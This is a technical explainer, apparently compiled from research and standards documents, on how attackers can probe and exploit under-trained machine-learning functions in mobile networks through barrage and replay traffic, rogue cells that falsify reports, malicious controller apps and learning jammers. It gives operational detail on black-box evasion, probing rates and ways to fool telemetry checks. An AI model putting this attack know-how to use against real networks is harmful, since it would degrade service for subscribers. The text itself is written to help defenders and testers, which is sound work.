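# Automated barrage and replay attacks on under-trained AI functions in mobile networks

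## AI functions in mobile networks and how attack traffic can find their weak spots

A mobile network connects phones, vehicles, sensors and other portable devices to one another and to the internet by radio. Running the network requires constant decisions about which antenna serves each device, how much radio capacity each device gets, and when a moving phone should switch to the next mast. Engineers used to write rules for nearly all of these decisions. Operators now leave some of them to machine-learning models, which learn from recorded examples, and the designers of the sixth generation of mobile networks (6G, expected around 2030) plan to build such models in from the start.

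A trained model tends to work well in situations that resemble its training data but can work badly in others. An attacker can search for these weak spots by sending large amounts of varied traffic, or by replaying recorded traffic where it no longer fits, and watching whether the network reacts badly. If it does, the attacker knows which situation to cause again. In the simplest version, the attacker needs only some devices with ordinary subscriptions, without a stolen password or a copy of the model.

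### The parts of a network, and the models in them

The device, which the standards call user equipment, measures the radio signals around it and reports the results. The radio access network (RAN) consists of base stations, each covering one or more areas called cells. The core network, which sits behind the RAN, is a set of software functions that check subscribers' identities, set up data sessions and pass traffic on to the internet. A separate controller tunes the RAN. In O-RAN, an industry architecture that opens the RAN's internal interfaces so that operators can mix vendors, this controller is called the RAN intelligent controller, or RIC. The near-real-time RIC runs applications called xApps and acts within roughly ten milliseconds to a second. The non-real-time RIC runs applications called rApps and works more slowly.

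Models can run in any of these places. Traffic steering, a typical task for the controller or the base stations, moves devices between cells or frequency bands so that one cell isn't congested while its neighbour is idle. It mostly does this through handover, the procedure that passes a live connection from one cell to another. A rule-based version compares signal strengths with a threshold, while a learned version can use much more information. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a technical report from the European telecoms standards body, describes a framework in which base stations give a model a device's location, predicted path and recent history in neighbouring cells. Much of that input originates from the devices, which an attacker can own.

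The base station and the device share the task of beam selection. A modern base station has dozens of antenna elements and can focus its signal into narrow beams, so it has to choose one for each device. In the conventional method, the base station sweeps through all the beams and the device reports the strongest, which uses up airtime. A model can instead predict the best beam from measurements of a few. When the prediction is wrong, the device has a weak link, or none, until the beams are measured again. The model may run on the device itself, and ETSI sets out several ways for the core network to deliver models to devices over the air.

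The 5G core already includes a standard function that can detect anomalies. This network data analytics function collects events from the other core functions and can flag devices that behave oddly. ETSI's list of odd behaviours includes switching back and forth between neighbouring cells, waking up unexpectedly and requesting service too often. A learned detector learns normal behaviour from telemetry (the measurements that network equipment reports and that models take as input) and raises an alarm when new telemetry departs from it. It can fail by missing an attack or by raising more false alarms than staff can handle.

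A function is AI-native if its normal operation depends on a trained model. A beam selector that cannot fall back on a full beam sweep is AI-native, while a detector that adds alerts to an engineer's screen is an aid, because the network runs without it. The difference matters in an attack because a person or a rule still has to accept an aid's bad output before it can affect the network.

### What 5G has and what 6G plans

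It is hard to establish from public documents how much of this runs in live 5G networks. *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson and the American operator AT&T, says the use of AI in mobile networks "has begun" and lists traffic steering, beamforming and anomaly detection among the use cases. A page later, it describes models for beamforming, energy saving and fault detection as still "being developed", and it gives no deployment figures. Besides the analytics function in the core, 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, has specified a framework for learned mobility optimisation, load balancing and energy saving in the 5G RAN. These standards define where a model can go, but they don't show that any operator has put one there.

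The uses of AI in 6G are still plans and predictions. *The Architectural Imperative of 6G*, the security consultancy Palindrome Technologies' reading of a 2026 advisory report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), says that 5G applies AI largely to operational management, whereas in 6G learned algorithms would optimise the radio link itself, manage spectrum sharing and orchestrate network slices (virtual networks that share the same equipment). *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) goes further and envisions a single foundation model (a large general-purpose model) underneath all the software agents in a 6G network. On that account, a flaw in the shared model would be a flaw in the entire network, while a corrupted 5G model harms one task within known bounds.

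That is one design among several, and nobody has settled on it. The Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), a group of governments that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, published its security and resilience principles for 6G on March 3, 2026. GCOT (2026) expects 6G to support AI natively, but says standardisation is still in its initial stages and lists how AI agents will act across networks among the "points of contention". Fully AI-native networks are therefore mostly in the future. The 5G functions that exist now are narrower, but testers can learn from them before the AI-native designs are settled.

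### How the attack works

A hypothetical operator runs a traffic-steering function that covers 1,000 cells and makes one decision per cell per second. For each decision, the model receives a summary of telemetry covering the number of devices the cell serves, the load on the cell and its neighbours, the signal strengths the devices report, and the number of recent handovers that failed. It then either leaves the devices alone or pushes a share of them towards a particular neighbour. The function makes 86.4 million of these decisions a day.

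Each of those inputs is one model query, on which the model makes one decision. If an attacker sends ten thousand packets through one cell within one second, they change a few numbers in one summary and count as a single query. The attacker can make more queries by varying the traffic from one second to the next or by being present in more cells, but not by sending faster in the same cell.

A barrage attack sends a large volume of varied, automated traffic to find inputs that make a function fail. (Barrage jamming is an older, unrelated term for flooding a radio band with noise.) A replay attack resends recorded messages, signals, measurements or traffic patterns at a time or place where they no longer fit. For example, an attacker could record the Monday morning rush at a railway station and reproduce its pattern in the same cell late on Sunday night. Each connection would look normal by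 itself, but the model may never have received input that combines a commuter crowd with empty trains and quiet neighbouring cells. Mobile protocols reject exact copies of protected signalling messages, but an attacker can reproduce an old pattern with new messages.

Both kinds of traffic can serve the same four-step logic:

1. The attacker varies the traffic. In the example, devices under their control join and leave cells, move about, and change how much data they demand, in combinations that ordinary users rarely produce.
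2. They observe the response. The steering model's output stays inside the network, but its effects reach the attacker's own devices as handovers, slower data or dropped connections.
3. They find an under-trained use case, a situation that the function may meet in service but that its training data covered thinly or not at all. The sign is a poor response that returns whenever the same conditions do.
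4. They bring the situation about again, at a time and place of their choosing.

Up to the third step, this is a probing campaign, a series of inputs sent to learn how a model behaves. Each input need not do any harm alone. Software testers do something similar, called fuzzing, when they feed a program masses of odd inputs until it crashes. A crash is easy to recognise, but a steering model given inputs its training didn't cover keeps returning poor decisions in the proper format.

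The fourth step causes the harm. Good average accuracy does not protect against it, because the operator measured accuracy over naturally occurring situations and an attacker can change how often each situation occurs. Suppose the steering function fails in only one situation, which occurs naturally in one decision out of a million. Across the 1,000 cells, that makes about 86 bad decisions a day, or one per cell roughly every twelve days. No user would notice, and the accuracy figures would not visibly change. An attacker who can hold one cell in that situation for an hour causes 3,600 bad decisions in a row in that cell.

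Finding the situation is harder than this suggests. The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning reports that recent techniques can fool a classifier without inside knowledge, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries (NIST, 2025). At one query per second in one cell, 1,000 queries take about 17 minutes. But those techniques assume that the attacker chooses each input exactly and reads back the model's answer, sometimes with a confidence score. An attacker targeting the steering function controls only part of each input, because thousands of other people are using the cells too. The attacker also sees the answer late and indirectly, and cannot tell whether a connection dropped because the model steered badly or because a lorry parked in front of the antenna. Seventeen minutes is therefore better read as a minimum, and the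 real time could be orders of magnitude longer. An attacker who keeps trying at the same rate, though, can send 86,400 queries a day in one cell.

### Flooding, crafted perturbations and poisoning

Plain flooding also uses large volumes of automated traffic, but it works by exhausting capacity. It is just as effective against a function with no model in it, and the harm ends soon after the traffic stops. A barrage uses the volume to gather information about the model. The harmful traffic that follows may be quite modest, so a defence that only watches for overload could miss it. A clumsy barrage may also congest a cell, and the tester then has to work out whether the model failed or the cell was full.

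Machine-learning researchers have studied evasion attacks the most. These attacks start from an input the model handles correctly and change it slightly, in a calculated direction, until the output flips. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) describes them for 6G as perturbations that humans cannot perceive. That description comes from image recognition and fits telemetry poorly, since nobody reads load counters second by second. Against an under-trained use case, an attacker doesn't need such small, calculated changes. An input can work because it is very different from anything in the training data.

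NIST points out that crafted inputs in network security have to respect the constraints of real traffic, and that methods developed for images tend to produce inputs that could never occur. Barrage and replay traffic avoid this problem because the network itself measures the telemetry they cause. However, the attacker can't steer the input to an exact point and has to rely on whatever failures the traffic happens to trigger.

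Poisoning corrupts a model by influencing the data on which it trains or retrains, whereas a barrage leaves the model unchanged and exploits an existing gap. An operator can respond to poisoning by restoring a clean earlier version, but after a successful barrage the earlier version probably has the same gap. The distinction is less clear when a function retrains on live traffic, since the attack traffic may end up in the next training set.

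### What the threat assessments cover

Government bodies, standards organisations and manufacturers have published assessments of AI risks in mobile networks. They generally treat poisoning and crafted inputs as attacks, and thin or outdated training data as a quality problem. Neither category fits an attacker who looks for areas where the training data is thin.

The most prominent American document is the *Report on Potential Security and Reliability Risks in 6G and Recommendations for Mitigation*, from the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council, a panel of industry and government experts that advises the FCC. The report was scheduled for a vote at the council's final meeting on March 24 (FCC, 2026). Ericsson, which took a leading role in the study, summarizes it in *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security*. The summary lists volumetric flooding among the traditional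 threats that will persist in 6G, and false base stations among the risks inherited from 4G and 5G. It lists native AI separately, as something that could widen the attack surface. Palindrome Technologies gives more detail on AI, listing three "high-probability risks": data poisoning, inputs crafted to get past security classifiers, and model inversion, which extracts sensitive information from a model's outputs. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* mentions manipulated algorithms, biased decisions and system-level failures.

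These are categories, and in the three accounts the council does not name a particular network function, trace a path from an attacker's device to a wrong decision, or quantify a risk. Palindrome's item on crafted inputs covers security classifiers, not steering or beam selection. In one of the six recommendations that Ericsson reproduces, the council asks industry to perform a detailed 6G threat analysis, so it evidently did not regard its own report as one.

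An earlier report from the same council, released in June 2025, covered AI in telecoms generally. Friedman (2025), in *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI*, quotes its warning that AI "can introduce new attack surfaces" and its call to protect training data, models and their parameters. FCC chairman Brendan Carr instead described the report as being about attackers who use AI to exploit weaknesses in communications networks, according to Communications Daily's *Carr AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC* (2025). Neither description covers the attacks considered here, in which the attacker leaves the model and its data alone and sends it traffic.

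The gap is clearest in the GCOT principles, which cover security and resilience in separate chapters. The security chapter covers poisoned training sets and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and calls for checks on where training data came from. The resilience chapter covers drift, the slow divergence between the world and the data a model learned from, and calls for operators to test and correct models before, during and after deployment. The principles also call for a failing AI system to disrupt the network only in a controlled way and for people to remain able to intervene. These measures would all help against a barrage attack, but a team that tests for drift will look at how traffic changes by itself over months and has no particular reason to consider how someone could deliberately change it in a single night.

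ETSI's report is the most specific about network functions, matching each use case with possible attacks. For mobility optimisation, an attacker who perturbs the input signals could trigger handovers to worse cells, degrading service in places they choose. For load balancing, a model poisoned with a hidden trigger could overload particular cells. For anomaly detection, small perturbations could make abnormal signals pass as normal with high confidence. These are the right consequences to worry about, and an attacker using a barrage would aim for them, but the evidence for them is weaker than the list suggests. ETSI infers the handover attack from the fact that network measurements form time series, and cites a general study of attacks on time-series models rather than an experiment on a network. The report mentions replay only as something encryption should prevent while a model is being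 sent to a device.

ETSI also nearly describes the under-training problem, but does not connect it to attackers. It explains that developers estimate a model's error on new data by testing the model on a held-back part of the existing data. The held-back part has the same gaps as the rest. If the operator's records contain no Sunday-night rush, the validation set won't either, and the model will pass without being tested on one.

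NIST's taxonomy addresses machine learning in general and comes closest to covering this attack. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A barrage on the steering function would be a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model, but can query it and has some control over its inputs. The aim would be either to disrupt service or to force wrong decisions. However, NIST explicitly excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy, and an under-trained use case is only an inaccuracy until someone exploits it. A security team using the taxonomy could reasonably pass the problem to the people responsible for model quality, who could reasonably regard deliberate attacks as the security team's job.

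The manufacturers mostly work from the same lists of threats. AT&T and Ericsson name poisoning, model skewing, inversion, input manipulation, model theft and supply-chain attacks, among others, and refer readers to NIST for guidance. They describe protections for open interfaces as mature, but say security for AI is in an "early, formative phase". They also expect attackers to use AI, which is particularly relevant to barrage attacks because automation makes it easy to produce varied and plausible traffic in bulk.

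No published study appears to have tested the whole attack on a mobile network, from automatically varying the traffic, to finding a situation the AI function was under-trained for, to deliberately repeating that situation. Researchers have tested some parts separately. No incident in a live network is on public record either, but this is limited evidence that none has occurred. GCOT still asks operators to share information about security incidents in their AI systems "where possible", which suggests that many don't. An operator might also not recognise such an attack, because in the logs of the hypothetical steering function it would look like one cell performing poorly for an hour.

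## Working out who can reach a function and what they could do

The attacker in the steering example had only some phones with ordinary subscriptions. Other outsiders could reach the same model by other routes, some of which offer far more control. An access map lists these routes and, for each kind of outsider, the model inputs they can influence, how fast they can change them, and what they can see of the result. Testers need the map before they design a test, to decide which inputs to vary and how far. Without it, they may spend their time on inputs that no outsider could produce.

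### Building the map

The easiest way to build the map is to work backwards from the model. The tester lists every number the model takes in, traces each one to the equipment that first measured it, and notes who controls each step along the way.

An AI function can depend on a longer chain of applications than it first appears. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic-steering function published by the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project, as a sequence of four xApps. A monitoring application collects reports from cells and devices and writes them to a database. Every 10 milliseconds, an anomaly detector picks out devices whose service looks abnormal. The steering application then uses a forecasting model to predict how well each neighbouring cell would serve those devices, and decides whether to move them. A map of the forecasting model alone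 would leave out the detector, even though the steering application considers moving only the devices it picks out.

An outsider can influence an input either by changing the conditions that the network measures or by falsifying the measurement. Encryption helps against only some kinds of falsification. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) encrypted E2, the interface that carries telemetry from base stations to the near-real-time controller. Their set-up hid the messages, exposed tampering and rejected replayed copies, and it added at most 50 microseconds of processing per packet. If the base station has processing power to spare, encryption can therefore rule out an interceptor on this link with little delay. It does not stop a phone from reporting a low data rate while getting a high one, an attack the paper also describes, because the base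 station encrypts the false figure and passes it on.

How fast an outsider can change an input depends on the slowest step between them and the model. In Groen and colleagues' ten-device test network, E2 carried updates every 250 milliseconds. At that rate, a function that decides once a second would have four reports per cell to summarise, and a very short burst of traffic might only shift an average slightly. Some inputs are much slower. If the model reads the number of handovers that failed in the past 15 minutes, an attacker can raise that number quickly but has to wait for it to fall.

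For the last column, the tester follows the model's decision outwards until it has an effect that an outsider can observe. For the hypothetical operator, the finished map might look like this:

| Outsider | Inputs they can influence | How fast | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber device | Its own signal report and data demand; the device count, by one | About a second | Its own handovers, data speed and dropped connections |
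| Group of devices | Device count and load in several neighbouring cells; the mix of signal reports; failed handovers | Seconds, or minutes if the devices have to travel | Which of the group's devices the network moves, and where to |
| Rogue or compromised cell | Every figure it reports about itself, true or false | At each report, perhaps several times a second | Exactly how many devices arrive and leave |
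| Third-party application on the controller | Any input that its permissions allow it to write | Between one decision and the next | Most or all inputs, and often the decisions |
| Customer of an exposed interface | None directly | Not applicable | Load and performance figures for the cells in its subscription |
| Jammer without a subscription | Signal quality and failed handovers nearby | Milliseconds for the signal, longer for the counts | Radio activity, and signs that a transmission failed |

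Some of these entries vary widely with time and place. An attacker's 20 phones make up about 9% of the devices in a cell that serves 200 others, but two thirds in the middle of the night, when the cell serves ten others. The tester should therefore record a range for each input and take the upper end from the quietest hours.

An operator may also need a row for companies that supply it with data. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) notes that the non-real-time controller can take in outside information through a dedicated interface. For example, if the steering function used a feed of public events to anticipate crowds, whoever ran the feed could list a fake concert.

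### Why visible feedback matters as much as access

An attacker who can change inputs but cannot see the results can only guess which changes did harm. Even crude feedback lets them repeat the changes that worked and drop the rest.

The clearest demonstration comes from network slicing, where a scheduler divides a base station's radio capacity among the slices in units called resource blocks. The scheduler can use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) tested such a scheduler against a jammer with a limited energy budget. The jammer had no copy of the scheduler and could neither send it inputs nor read its decisions. It could sense which blocks were free and detect the short notice that a device sends back when a transmission fails. The notice has a distinctive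 length and timing, so the jammer didn't have to decode it.

Using only a count of those notices, the jammer trained its own model to maximise them, and did more damage than jammers with the same budget that picked blocks at random or went for the greatest immediate effect. Shi and colleagues then tried several defences, including one in which devices send misleading failure notices. Adding randomness to the scheduler's decisions worked better than falsifying the notices, and combining defences worked best. A defender can therefore reduce what outsiders learn even where it cannot keep them out.

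An attacker who controls phones can learn about the steering function by watching which of them it moves. Suppose the function pushes a random 30% of a cell's devices towards a neighbour. An attacker with one phone learns almost nothing from whether it moves. With 20 phones, the attacker can estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, and with 100 phones to within about five. (These are standard errors, so a fair number of estimates would be further out.) A real function would choose devices by their signal strength, which makes the estimate harder to interpret, but a larger group of phones still gives the attacker a better view of the model and more influence over it.

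Outsiders can also pool their access. Gajjar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Y1, the interface through which an O-RAN controller gives authorised customers live analytics about the radio network. A customer with valid credentials subscribed to the analytics and forwarded them to a jammer outside the network. Using simple rules, the jammer was as effective as one that transmits constantly, but used much less energy and airtime. On the map, the customer has no influence over any input and the jammer has a poor view of the network, but together they could observe the network well and influence its inputs. Before granting read-only access that looks harmless, an operator should consider what the customer could do with that access and a few phones or a radio transmitter.

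### Attacks from inside the controller

Most experiments on Open RAN have given the attacker an application on the controller (an xApp), and the early ones also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the target model. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, attacked an xApp that classifies radio interference so that the base station can respond to it. Their malicious xApp altered the data in a shared database, and the classifier's accuracy on simulated 5G signals fell from 99.9% to zero. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, did the same with real radios. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for a classifier that uses images of the radio spectrum, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for one that uses performance figures.

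Gajjar and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know how the target model works but can read the same telemetry and see the label the model assigns to each sample. The attacker trains a copy on these pairs, and the closest copy agreed with the original on 99.6% of samples. The attacker then uses the copy to work out how to alter the telemetry so that the original mislabels it.

Calculating a separate alteration for each sample took 1.4 seconds with one of the larger copies and 4 seconds with another, too slow for a controller that acts within one second. The attacker therefore prepares one alteration in advance and adds it to every sample. The attacker looks for an alteration u, no larger than a limit ε, such that C(x + u) differs from C(x) for most samples x, where C(x) is the label that the model gives to x.

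The attacker worked out the alterations for the interference classifier by watching 350 of the model's decisions, without choosing any of the inputs as it would in a probing campaign. In the hypothetical network, an application that could see the steering decisions for all 1,000 cells would collect 350 of them in about a third of a second. An attacker who could see only one cell would need nearly six minutes, and phones would show each decision only imprecisely.

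Fooling the classifier took a fairly large alteration. With ε at 0.1, the single alteration made from the best copy left the classifier 98.8% accurate. With ε at 0.5, accuracy fell to 37.3%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. In the over-the-air test, the researchers also switched on a jammer. Normally the xApp detects jamming and the base station adapts its transmission rate. The xApp failed to detect the jamming while the malicious application was attacking it, so the base station kept to a fixed rate and users got more errors and lower speeds.

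The same study covered a power-saving rApp, which switches extra cells on and off according to how busy the area is. The attacker worked from 500 observed decisions and tried to force one particular wrong answer. With ε at 0.5, the most effective copy produced that answer in 69% of attempts and some wrong answer in 90%. Gajjar and colleagues then measured the consequences on a network emulator. When the attack switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time, their users crowded onto the remaining cell and throughput dropped abruptly. The rApp's data came at 15-minute intervals. If it also decided every 15 minutes, an attacker watching one site would need more than five days to see 500 decisions, so being able to watch many sites matters even more here.

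The two over-the-air studies disagree about defences. Chiejina and colleagues got the best results from distillation, which retrains a model on another model's softened outputs and restored accuracy to 96% and 98.3%. Gajjar and colleagues found that adversarial training, which adds altered samples to the training data, held up better, although larger alterations still got past it. Adversarial training may have done worse for Chiejina and colleagues because their training data covered too narrow a range. They used alterations of a single size, with ε at 0.02, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes, up to 0.5.

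### A cell that falsifies its reports

Aizikovich and colleagues placed the attacker at the edge of the network instead of at the controller. In their scenario, several operators share a radio network, and each is paid for the devices it serves. One operator reports false figures about its own cell so that the steering function sends it devices that other cells should have served.

The target is the forecasting model in the four-part steering chain. The malicious operator knows which kind of steering the network uses but has no copy of the forecasting model, so it trains a substitute. It then looks for changes to its reports that will move the forecast into a better category, on a scale of poor, average, good and excellent, and from then on sends the altered reports, which the controller accepts as ordinary telemetry. The study does not report how many queries this took.

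The researchers ran the real open-source controller software and connected it to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving devices. The malicious cell served an average of 4.27 devices when it sent accurate reports and 10.61 when it sent false ones. This is a 148% increase, not the 248.5% the researchers state, which is the ratio of the two averages. One neighbour's average fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports at once, both gained devices and the same neighbour lost half of its devices. The researchers counted devices per cell and did not measure speeds or dropped connections, so the harm to users is an inference, though a reasonable one when a model sends people to a cell based on false figures.

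The proposed defence, MARRS, checks whether a cell's reports fit the rest of the network. It uses autoencoders, which are models that compress data and then try to rebuild it. They rebuild familiar patterns better than unfamiliar ones. For each cell, one autoencoder compresses 11 measurements taken over a short period. MARRS combines the result with an average of the other cells' compressed data, and another autoencoder tries to rebuild the original measurements from the combination. If the rebuilt measurements differ from the originals by more than a threshold, MARRS marks the report as untrusted. All the training data came from normal operation, so MARRS needs no examples of attacks.

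In tests, MARRS caught every malicious report, and its overall accuracy was 99.2%. A simpler version that looked at each cell separately reached 91.7%, which supports the idea of comparing cells. The precision of MARRS was 95.8%, so about one alarm in 24 was false. These figures imply that it flagged about 1% of truthful reports. If the hypothetical operator used MARRS to check each of the 1,000 cells once a second, the operator would get around ten false alarms every second. Aizikovich and colleagues also tested a version that judges several windows together, which removed the false alarms but could miss some malicious reports.

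MARRS is suited to detecting a cell that reports false figures, because those figures will probably conflict with reports from neighbouring cells and the cell's own devices. Attack traffic from real phones creates no such conflict, because the load is real and the neighbouring cells measure its effects correctly. MARRS might still flag this traffic as unusual, but it might equally flag legitimate load, such as the crowd at a football match. The experiments did not cover either case, nor an attacker who knows about the monitor and chooses false figures to evade it.

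### Attacks on learned slicing

The attacks in the experiments on learned slicing start outside the network, as a barrage from subscriber devices would. Besides Shi and colleagues' jammer, *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that cannot read the channel on which the base station announces its allocations and has to infer them by sensing the spectrum. A newer simulation measures how jamming affects the service that operators promise their customers. Lu, Yan and colleagues list it among the attack studies in their survey of reinforcement learning for radio access networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026).

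In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) modelled one cell with three slices: mobile broadband, connections that need very high reliability and little delay, and large numbers of simple machines such as sensors. The base station has 11 resource blocks in each time slot, and the slices need five, three and one of them when active. The jammer can jam up to five blocks. Like Shi and colleagues' jammer, it learns only from radio activity and failure notices.

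The jammer learned to mostly avoid the broadband slice, because jamming it would have used up the whole budget. Jamming the other two slices took only four blocks in total, so the jammer could hit both at once. Both then often violated their service agreements, while broadband was little affected. When the jamming stopped, broadband recovered quickly and the other two took longer.

It is less clear that the learned scheduler was to blame. The three slices need nine blocks between them and the base station has 11, so a fixed rule could simply serve every active slice in every slot. That rule would lose the jammed transmissions as well. The slow recovery is better evidence of a weakness in learning. Schedulers of this kind keep an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. In the basic form that Shi and colleagues used, the scheduler updates the estimate after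 every decision:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward received and s′ the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Jamming makes r small, so Q falls for actions that would normally be good and stays low until enough successful transmissions have raised it again. Tashman and Cherkaoui also attribute some of the delay to the agreements, which look back over 20 slots and set demanding targets. Demanding targets are a better explanation for the high-reliability slice, which must have 95% of its requests served, than for the sensor slice, whose 80% target is the lowest of the three.

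This lasting effect is a form of poisoning, so it would not occur in a model that the operator had trained in advance and then frozen. Such a model could still have gaps in its training, but this kind of jammer does not look for them.

The nearest experiment to a barrage from a subscriber device is a simulation by Shi and Sagduyu (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*. Their attacker competes with three real users by asking a learned scheduler for capacity that nobody needs, and makes requests no more often than an ordinary user. It can sense how many resource blocks are free and learns how many to ask for. The simulation ran for 10,000 slots of 0.23 milliseconds, and the attacker sent about 5,000 fake requests in those 2.3 seconds of network time.

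The harm to real users was large. The scheduler is trained to maximise its total reward from the requests it serves, weighted by priority. Its reward from real requests fell from 1,783 to 523, but its total reward, including fake requests, rose to 2,593. An operator who watched only the total would have seen an improvement.

Most of the loss came from ordinary starvation, though. Shi and Sagduyu ran the same attack on a scheduler that serves requests in order of arrival, and the reward from real requests fell from 1,416 to 429, a drop similar in proportion to the learned scheduler's. A scheduler that picks the most valuable requests of the moment kept 653, more than the learned one, although it did worse when there was no attack. The learned scheduler holds capacity back for valuable future requests, which hurt it once the attacker was supplying them, but the effect of this weakness was modest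 compared with the total loss.

An attacker could cut the real reward to 614 without any learning, by always asking for a single block. Asking for random amounts cut it only to 1,630, so varied traffic by itself did little. The most effective fake requests also claimed a high priority. Commercial networks set priority largely by the customer's subscription, so an attacker with ordinary phones would be less able to claim a high one. However, Shi and Sagduyu found that the attack still did considerable damage when the fake requests had varied priorities.

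### How far the experiments support the threat

The experiments leave little doubt that false telemetry can cause a learned function to make bad decisions that harm service. They have shown this with real radios, real controller software and no inside knowledge of the model. They are much weaker evidence that someone could find an under-trained use case and deliberately create it.

Most of the attacks on xApps and rApps are evasion attacks, which can work even when a model has plenty of training data. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how many situations the data missed or how easily an outsider could find one. The large alterations in the black-box study might also have produced inputs unlike those in the classifier's training data. A tester could check by adding random noise of the same size. If the noise did as much harm, the alterations did not need to be carefully calculated,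 and gaps in the training data would be a likely cause.

Like the official threat assessments, Lu and colleagues' survey puts underrepresented conditions and deliberate manipulation under separate headings. None of the attacks it describes involves searching for underrepresented conditions.

Access is the other difficulty, because an ordinary subscriber cannot write to a controller's database or send messages on a cell's behalf. Some studies do describe attacks that start from a phone. Lu and colleagues mention one in which compromised phones or jammers falsify reports of signal power, and Aizikovich and colleagues mention another in which manipulated signals from a phone mislead the anomaly detector and a model that rates service quality. Both attacks still use crafted signals or reports. The attack in the flooding study used requests that the network would accept as genuine, but it exploited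 a shortage of capacity.

Gajjar and colleagues reply that inside access is plausible because Open RAN lets other companies in. Operators have shown interest in app stores for controller applications, and phone app stores regularly let malicious software through despite their checks. O-RAN's security requirements include certificates, signed packages and limits on what each application can read and write. But a signed application can contain dormant code, an operator can grant write access when read access would be enough, and most controllers don't monitor how an application behaves after installation. Aizikovich and colleagues make a similar argument about cells. Operators already share equipment, including indoor cells in Britain that serve customers of four networks, and an attacker could also compromise a cell through its supply chain.

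This makes inside access plausible but does not show that it is common. One operator's steering model may not rely on another's reports even if they share a mast or an indoor cell, and an operator caught falsifying reports could lose its contract. An intruder who can write to the database may also be able to send commands to base stations, and would then not need to fool a model. The best reason to fool one anyway is concealment, because a bad decision by a legitimate application looks like a fault.

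The telecoms breaches that Gajjar and colleagues cite also give limited reason for alarm about these attacks. A misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 exposed the locations of users' devices, and intruders took customer data from NTT Com in Japan and SK Telecom in South Korea. All three breaches leaked data, but there are no reports that anyone changed a model's inputs.

A barrage attacker, however, can use real traffic and mainly lacks a clear view of how the model responds. A leaked feed of the model's decisions or of detailed load figures would provide that view. The most worrying combination of access for this threat is a group of phones and one read-only source of telemetry, which none of these experiments tested.

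## Finding the situations a model was not trained for

An attacker has to infer which use cases are under-trained from what happens to a few phones. The operator has the training data and can look for gaps directly, before sending any test traffic. This gives the operator a list of situations to test first. The operator still has to test for failures, because a model can perform well in conditions missing from its training data and badly in conditions the data covers.

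### Absent, rare and outdated situations

Some situations are missing from the training data altogether. If the hypothetical operator gathered its records before it had any cells in railway tunnels, the steering model was never trained on the telemetry that a full train produces when it enters a tunnel.

Other situations appear in the training data, but only rarely. Training reduces a model's average error, and ten samples in a million hardly affect that average, so training does little to correct the model's mistakes on them.

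A model can also have plenty of data that is out of date, so that the same inputs now require a different answer. Suppose the operator moves one of a cell's frequency bands to another site, and the model's telemetry doesn't include capacity. The device counts and signal strengths look the same as last month, but pushing more devices towards that cell now overloads it.

*Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) uses probabilities to distinguish virtual drift from real concept drift, where x is the inputs and ω is the right answer. In virtual drift, P(x) changes while P(ω | x) stays the same, so the network meets different situations but the right answer to each is unchanged. In real concept drift, P(ω | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Counting training samples can reveal the absent and rare situations that virtual drift would expose, but it can't reveal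 real concept drift, because the inputs look familiar. To detect real concept drift, the tester needs recent samples with known outcomes.

### Training data from somewhere else

Developers often train controllers in simulators, where trial and error can't disrupt anyone's service. Simulators run fast because they omit details of real networks. *MORPH* (2026) lists retransmissions of damaged packets, control signalling overhead and processing delays among the usual omissions in O-RAN work. *Virne* (2025), a simulator for placing virtual network functions on shared hardware, averages out short queues, gives the controller data on the whole network by default, and assumes that background processes use no computing power. A model trained this way has no examples of late or incomplete telemetry, however many samples it is trained on.

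The most informative measurements come from outside telecoms. *CALF* (2026) trained software to balance a pole on a moving cart while its messages crossed a network. Versions trained in a clean simulation lost about four fifths of their score over poor Wi-Fi, while those trained with simulated delays and lost packets lost 20.6%. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) also found a severe loss of performance when a simulator-trained agent was moved to a physical test platform. Closer to mobile networks, *A 3GPP-Compliant Benchmark Dataset for RIS-Aided Beyond 5G Networks* (2026) tested models for radio links that bounce off controllable reflecting panels. Their accuracy fell when the simulated conditions changed, and fell most on real measurements.

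Real training data can also leave out the places where a model will be used. The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) warns that a model can fail when it moves to cells, operators or frequency bands that its training data did not include. It recommends holding back whole cells for testing. If developers hold back random records instead, the model has already trained on other records from the same cells, so the test is a poor measure of how it will perform in new ones.

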